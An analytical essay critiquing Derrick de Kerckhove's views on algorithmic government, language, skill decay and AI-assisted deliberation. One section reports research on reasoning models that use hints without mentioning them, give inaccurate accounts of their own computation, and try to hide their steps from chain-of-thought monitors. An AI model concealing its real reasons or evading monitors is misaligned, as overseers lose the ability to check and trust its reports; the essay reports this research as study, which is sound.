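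China's surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang comes closer to what de Kerckhove fears. Human Rights Watch (2019), in *China's Algorithms of Repression*, reverse-engineered a police app used there and found that the system behind it flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using too much electricity. The software extended the reach of officials, who still decided whom to detain. Detainees had no effective appeal.

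### Singapore

De Kerckhove told Magalhães that Singapore was already applying the datacratic model. He explained his reasoning in his 2016 column, where he remembered the city as dirty and neglected in 1975 and said he found it clean and prosperous in 2004. He credited Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister until 1990, with harsh rules against litter and vandalism. He credited Lee's son, Lee Hsien Loong, with replacing his father's *democratura* with "the government of the algorithm". Under this system, sensors, cameras and phones would supply the data, and the verdict and penalty would follow automatically. In March 2019 he added that nobody could contest the penalty.

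The dates do not fit the idea that government by data made Singapore clean. Singapore launched its Smart Nation programme in 2014, ten years after the visit that impressed de Kerckhove, and it cleaned up its river between 1977 and 1987. Sewers, resettlement, fines and inspectors made the city clean. Penalties also do not simply follow from data, because anyone fined for littering can refuse to pay and have a court hear the case.

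A better test came during the pandemic, when ministers assured Singaporeans that TraceTogether, the national contact-tracing programme, would use their data only to trace infections. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could obtain the data too. After public anger, parliament passed a law allowing police access only for investigations of serious crimes. Politicians set the goal, broke their own assurance and wrote the new limit. De Kerckhove was right that a state which collects data for one purpose will be tempted to use it for another, but wrong about who gives in to the temptation. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959, and opponents of surveillance have to persuade or defeat that party more than any algorithm.

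### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government has come closest to his image in outward form. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant from the state's online services portal, as a minister responsible for public procurement. Rama said it would gradually take over awarding government contracts and make tenders completely free of corruption. Diella appeared on screen as a woman in traditional dress and addressed parliament in a recorded speech. The opposition protested that the appointment was unconstitutional.

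The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister. The government set the goal, and a state agency built the software with Microsoft's help. At the launch, the government did not explain what human oversight there would be. In December 2025, a court ordered house arrest for the agency's director and her deputy after anti-corruption prosecutors accused them of rigging tenders. The accusation did not concern Diella's decisions, but it exposes a weakness in the plan, because whoever writes the criteria or supplies the data can favour a bidder before any program compares the offers.

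A company that loses a contract can complain to Albania's procurement commission, but it needs to know the reasons for the decision to challenge them. Unlike a minister, a program can't go to prison for awarding a contract corruptly. If Diella's title led people to stop asking which official was responsible, it would protect the corruption that Rama said he wanted to end.

### "Electronic fascism" and a new social contract

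In his gloomiest statement on the subject, an interview with the newspaper La Stampa (Mastrolilli, 2020, *De Kerckhove*), de Kerckhove says that nobody can avoid general social control and that "electronic fascism" will come. He expects people to remedy this afterwards with a new social agreement, because they are not yet robots and will not become robots. He does not define "electronic fascism". Historical fascism had leaders and parties, and he names present-day politicians whom he regards as tyrants. Both facts are hard to reconcile with a future in which rulers vanish.

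He told Mastrolilli that European data protection law was good but insufficient, and that people needed a more ambitious interface through which to negotiate their autonomy. He said that algorithms would decide everything, and more coherently than humans do. A young man's digital twin would be able to tell him whether the person he loves is right for him, he said, but the final decision must be his own.

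That principle works for the young man's love affair, which is his own business. It cannot settle who pays tax or gets a public contract, because the people affected cannot each make the final decision. They need reasons and a way to appeal. The General Data Protection Regulation, which de Kerckhove had dismissed a few months earlier, partly meets this need by giving people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. Since February 2025 the European Union has also banned certain kinds of social scoring, contrary to his 2021 prediction that the Chinese model would impose itself on the West.

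In 2019 de Kerckhove had specified one term of the new contract, transparency in both directions, so that citizens could see their government as clearly as it sees them. This would help journalists and courts, and it answers Danaher's worry about hidden data. But it would not make citizens as powerful as officials, because an official who reads a citizen's file can stop a payment the same day, while a citizen who reads the official's file must find a lawyer or wait for an election. He also does not say who would negotiate the contract or what would make a government keep it.

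### The meta-city

His 2022 proposal, the meta-city, is more practical. It is a working digital copy of a real city, which residents enter as avatars, digital twins or visitors. Officials could use it to test services, plan traffic and manage the budget. Residents could see a proposed street or building in its surroundings before construction, and negotiate with the council about it. De Kerckhove hopes this would revive civic pride, and he wants schools to use the meta-city to teach civic life. The laws of the physical city would apply, and people could own property in the copy only if they owned it in reality. He also asks for detailed rules on privacy and surveillance.

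By Danaher's standard, this is de Kerckhove's best answer. A resident who can walk through a simulation of a planned road junction understands the decision better than one who has only the engineers' report, and can object while there is still time. But the simulation depends on its designers' choices. A model that measures drivers' delays but not noise will make a wider road look better than it is, so residents would have to be able to inspect and dispute its assumptions.

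Under de Kerckhove's rules, residents may propose changes to buildings, streets and services, but they need the council's permission even to simulate them. A council could therefore prevent anyone from showing that its plan was worse than the alternative. He also suggests that residents' personal twins could help with public decisions, and he cites a project by the Japanese company Fujitsu to reproduce a whole society's behaviour digitally. A council with such a model might find it quicker to consult simulated residents than real ones.

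The three-dimensional copy is probably the less important part of the idea. Barcelona's Decidim platform has let residents propose and debate city measures since 2016 without such a copy. Residents get their influence from the right to put a proposal forward, get an answer with reasons and challenge a refusal. The meta-city also does little for someone whose case has no location on a map, such as the woman refused a benefit. She needs an official who can explain the refusal and has the authority to reverse it.

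## How algorithms displace language and human judgment

An official who explains a refusal has to put reasons into words, and the person refused has to be able to follow them and answer back. De Kerckhove thinks that whole societies are losing this kind of exchange. He made the case in an April 2022 talk, at an event organised with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and in his May 2023 manifesto for Media Duemila. Neither text sets the argument out in order, but de Kerckhove reasons roughly as follows:

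1. Language is a culture's operating system, meaning that it organises how people think and behave.
2. Language leads to decisions through deliberation and understanding.
3. Algorithms reach decisions without either.
4. People are handing more and more of their decisions to algorithms.
5. People lose the skills they stop using.
6. A society whose members have lost these skills can no longer judge matters together, so its democracy weakens.

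De Kerckhove takes from Harari the idea that language is every community's operating system, and applies it to systems of writing. An operating system controls every other program on a computer. Anyone who has moved from Windows to an Apple machine, he writes, knows how tedious the change is, and a whole culture will find it far more painful. In a later essay, *NaturArchy from the Point-of-View to the Point-of-Being*, de Kerckhove (2024) credits alphabetic writing with generating education, constitutions and law, and with supporting a "common-sense" that most people shared without spelling it out.

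The metaphor explains why a change in how people use words might reach courts and classrooms at the same time. But a computer normally runs one operating system at a time, whereas algorithms depend on language throughout. Laws authorise them, contracts govern them, and people now give them instructions in ordinary sentences. In a debate with de Kerckhove, transcribed in Centro Culturale di Milano's *Artificiale e reale, la sfida* (2024), the computer scientist Emanuele Frontoni says that the best prompt writer in his laboratory studied literature and wrote a linguistics thesis. De Kerckhove partly concedes this dependence on language when he writes that the digital system "co-opts" literacy.

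Language does not always lead to decisions through deliberation, either. In the 2022 talk, de Kerckhove said that the first human words worked like animal cries and that reflection came with writing. A sergeant's order still works like a cry. Deliberation, which he treats as a property of language, belongs only to some uses of it, such as a jury's discussion, which also needs rules that give everyone a turn.

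The talk's title, "From *senso* to the algorithm", plays on an Italian word that can mean "meaning", "bodily sense" or "direction". De Kerckhove calls the senses our first algorithms because someone who touches a hot stove pulls back before interpreting anything. He says digital algorithms give direction in the same way, without a body or meaning. This describes a satellite navigator quite well, but it would be a poor description of a court, which owes a convicted person its reasons.

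### The lost referent

De Kerckhove calls the result an "epistemological crisis", in which people can no longer agree on how to tell facts from opinions. He attributes it to the loss of the *referent*, the thing in the world that a word or image refers to and can be checked against. In 2022 he argued that Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin no longer needed a referent. Politicians have always lied, but in his view these two lie systematically and in defiance of all evidence, and need only to be understood and believed. He said that money was losing its referent too, citing NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that let a mediocre artist sell work at an enormous price. The NFT market collapsed soon afterwards, which suggests that prices can stay detached from anything real only for a while.

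De Kerckhove attributes the three-part model of signifier, signified and referent to Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss founder of modern linguistics. Saussure's sign has only two parts, a sound pattern and a concept, and excludes the thing it refers to. This account comes from the *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which two colleagues compiled from students' notes after his death. De Kerckhove's version is closer to the triangle of symbol, thought and referent that C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards drew in *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923).

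His argument still holds after the correction, with one change. If Saussure's sign never contained a referent, it cannot have lost one. Instead, people and institutions must now be less in the habit of checking statements against the world. De Kerckhove lets the referent exist in "common sense" as well as in reality, so that his definition covers fiction and art. But under that definition, a conspiracy theory that ten thousand people share has a referent too, so he needs a narrower definition in which the referent exists only in reality.

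Two prize-winning pictures convinced de Kerckhove in spring 2023 that the crisis had arrived. The World Press Photo of the Year showed rescuers carrying Iryna Kalinina, a pregnant woman, on a stretcher after Russia bombed a maternity hospital in Mariupol. (De Kerckhove mistakenly writes that she was running out of the ward.) Neither she nor her baby survived, and Russian official media dismissed the photo as a fake. The German artist Boris Eldagsen won a Sony award for an image of two women, then refused the prize because he had made the image with AI. De Kerckhove had trusted photographs for more than seventy years, and he wrote that his trust was shattered for ever. He argued that fake news distorts an existing situation, while a generated picture invents the situation as well.

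De Kerckhove makes the same argument about generated text. He writes that its statements are based on the prompt and not on evidence, and that even accurate facts with proper references are only part of the simulation. This goes too far, because a sentence about the height of Mount Etna is true or false regardless of what produced it, and a reader can look it up.

In 2023 the German magazine Die Aktuelle printed an invented interview with the former racing driver Michael Schumacher, which shows the loss more exactly. The article was about a real person, but he had never spoken the words. Readers lacked *provenance*, a reliable record of where the words came from. De Kerckhove quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who points out that early designs for digital networks preserved provenance and that the web dropped it.

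### Do models decide without understanding?

The claim that algorithms decide without deliberation or understanding was easier to defend in May 2023 than it is now. De Kerckhove compared language models with machine translation, which he described as matching answers to requests and picking the best one by statistical ranking. Current models can write out long reasoning before they answer, and anyone can ask them to justify the answer.

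De Kerckhove nearly dropped the claim himself in March 2024, after a test of Anthropic's model Claude 3. The testers hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a mass of documents on programming, business strategy and careers, then asked about it. The model found the sentence and added that it seemed out of place and might have been inserted as a joke or to test its attention. De Kerckhove took this as evidence of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. He concluded that metacognition is programmable and that consciousness may be too. A program that monitored its own strategies would be deliberating in at least some sense. Seven weeks later, however, he wrote that the algorithm uses words only to give instructions and commands.

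The pizza remark is weak evidence of self-monitoring, because the model had noticed something odd about the documents, not about its own processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested whether models can notice changes in their own processing. He planted the internal activity associated with a particular concept in a running model, then asked whether it detected an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, identified the concept about 20 percent of the time, which shows some self-monitoring, but far too little to rely on.

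In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasons are the ones that produced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

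In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how a smaller Claude model added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

Models still need their written reasoning for some tasks. Emmons and colleagues, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), gave models tasks too hard to complete without writing out the steps. The models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read those steps. A model can use a hint without mentioning it, but it can't as easily do a long calculation without writing it out. Laboratories have since replaced the models in all these experiments, so the percentages are only a guide to how current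 models behave.

People also explain their choices with reasons that did not influence them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the right. The shoppers said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had affected them. De Kerckhove therefore overstates both how far language works through understanding and how far machines work without it.

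A better argument in the manifesto concerns responsibility. Journalists answer for their words to the law and to their colleagues. If a model writes an article and the journalist only skims it, de Kerckhove argues, people will hold the algorithm mainly responsible. But a program cannot answer for an article, whether or not it understood what it wrote, just as Albania's virtual minister cannot answer for a contract.

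### Cognitive capital and the decay of skills

In the 2024 essay, de Kerckhove writes that algorithms are already better than the best experts at life-and-death decisions in medicine, law, defence and finance, but he gives no figures. Algorithms also do some work in these fields that people never did. In the debate that Centro Culturale di Milano transcribed, Frontoni described software that watches the movements of premature babies weighing 600 or 700 grams and detects asymmetries that help a doctor decide on treatment. No person could watch the babies around the clock, and the doctor still prescribes the drug. Frontoni suggested changing "challenge" in the evening's title to "alliance". De Kerckhove, who spoke next, said that nothing is more hostile to the individual than the digital, because it empties people of what they contain.

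De Kerckhove uses "contents" to mean cognitive capital, which people build up by testing what they read against experience. As this capital shrinks, he argues, they become less resistant to opinions that stir their emotions. He thinks the loss starts with language. Pupils and publishers were neglecting grammar and spelling before language models arrived, and he believes people give up some individual power when they stop looking for the right word.

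Doctors provide some of the best evidence that skills decay. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. It compared 1,443 examinations that experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall.

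In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, with half randomly assigned to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. People who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. The group was small and took the quiz immediately after the task, and the experiment tested how well people learned a new skill, not whether they lost existing ones.

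For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. This fits de Kerckhove's prediction that people who delegate store less in their minds, but it does not show that the ChatGPT users had become worse writers.

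These findings support the claim about unused skills in the narrow form that the research on the Vai suggested. De Kerckhove's conclusion about democracy depends on a broader decline in judgment, which none of the three experiments measured.

### Machines in group discussion

That conclusion also assumes that algorithms replace discussion, but some researchers have used them to support discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the best-known attempt in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in studies with more than 5,000 people in Britain.

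Participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, so the system could put forward those with the widest support. The members criticised the leading draft and the model revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided at the end than at the start.

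This counts against the idea that algorithms must bypass language, since people gave the system their reasons in sentences and got sentences back. But they wrote to the machine and not to each other, so nobody had to answer a stranger's objection directly. The system also did not check facts, so a group could leave in full agreement about something false, which is the danger de Kerckhove describes when he writes about the referent.

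A design that keeps people talking to each other avoids the first of these problems. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle and colleagues paired about 1,500 Americans who disagreed about gun control for online conversations. In some pairs, a model suggested more considerate ways for one person to phrase a message, which that person could use or ignore. The partners of people who got this help rated the conversations more highly and showed more respect for opposing views, though opinions on guns did not change.

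Such tools only help people who agree to use them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) and found that they were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected the AI-run discussion to be of lower quality. Those who already thought well of AI were less reluctant, so a council that switched to AI moderators might hear from a different set of residents. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people who rely on a mediator get worse at arguing without one, as de Kerckhove's theory predicts.

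### Labels, journalists and better questions

De Kerckhove wants people to know when a machine is speaking to them. The manifesto quotes Harari, Lanier and the Franciscan ethicist Paolo Benanti in support. Lanier adds that programs that make fake images should label them. De Kerckhove also asked European governments to hold a conference on how AI affects language, and to consider adding the "industrialisation of disinformation" to the European Union's categories of AI risk.

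The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains much of what he wanted. It requires companies to mark generated images, sound and text in a form software can detect, and to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Publishers must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exemption matches his argument that journalists can take responsibility for a text whatever tool they used to write it.

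However, readers may take a label about a text's origin as a verdict on its truth. Altay and Gilardi, in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024), tested such labels on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The labels lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. An agency that labelled its accurate machine-written reports would therefore lose some trust that a dishonest site would keep by leaving off the label.

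In May 2024 de Kerckhove called journalists the last line of defence for the exchange of meaning between humans. He regards journalism as the only constantly updated link between the public and the world. He also knows that journalists are among the heaviest users of language models and that financial pressure pushes them towards shortcuts. In March 2023 he argued that machines cannot replace a journalist's critical sense, and cited ChatGPT's agreement as support. An argument he published two months later implies that ChatGPT's answer had no referent.

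De Kerckhove's crowdprompting, in which experts question a model together, is a smaller but more workable idea. He likes to recall McLuhan's joke about a twenty-first-century man who runs down the street shouting that we have all the answers, and asks what the questions are. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people who question a machine learn more than those who only accept its output. But the experts in a crowdprompt already have plenty of cognitive capital. De Kerckhove's own design students would gain more from the practice, though they would need a teacher to check whether they had understood the answers.

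At the end of the 2024 essay, de Kerckhove proposes a much stranger remedy, which is to replace the reader's detached "point-of-view" with a "point-of-being", a bodily sense of belonging to the surrounding world. He looks to quantum physics for support. Entangled particles stay correlated at any distance, and he takes this as a sign that nothing in nature is separate. But physicists observe entanglement in carefully isolated systems, and it gives people no way to feel connected to a forest or to each other. Attention to breathing and touch may do people good, but they can't use it to determine whether a photograph is genuine.

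### Fear of AI

De Kerckhove's statements about the danger of AI vary with the occasion. In late March 2023, more than 1,000 people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with technological risk, calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. De Kerckhove wrote that fear was justified, because we do not know where we are going. On 1 June he rejected the fear that AI would seize control of language and colonise human beings for purposes that have little to do with their own. He still wanted regulation, but he didn't want fear to guide it. In April 2024, after Chinese scientists presented a simulated child called Tong Tong, he said he felt more curiosity than fear.

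De Kerckhove's confidence in June 2023 rested on past recoveries from technological change. Such recoveries are reasonably good evidence about social upheaval but poor evidence about extinction, since only survivors can look back on a recovery. Earlier media also did not carry out tasks by themselves. An alphabet or a telegraph could spread a dangerous plan, but people had to execute it.

Nuclear war is the catastrophe de Kerckhove has written about most directly. In 2022 and 2024 he linked that danger to the breakdown of shared sense. On this view, the immediate threat comes from leaders and populations who can no longer agree on facts, and AI could contribute to a disaster without hostile aims, by spreading falsehoods and weakening the judgment of people who might have resisted them.

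In November 2026 de Kerckhove told the newspaper La Nazione that AI "will not annihilate us, but it all depends on us", and that we are not the masters of the world. Zazoom's *Il sociologo de Kerckhove* (2026) carries the statement, which he made before a conference in Florence on AI and century-old craft businesses. His prediction that AI will not annihilate us is therefore conditional, because bad enough human choices could prove it wrong. It also depends on people who, by his own account, are losing the ability to judge for themselves.
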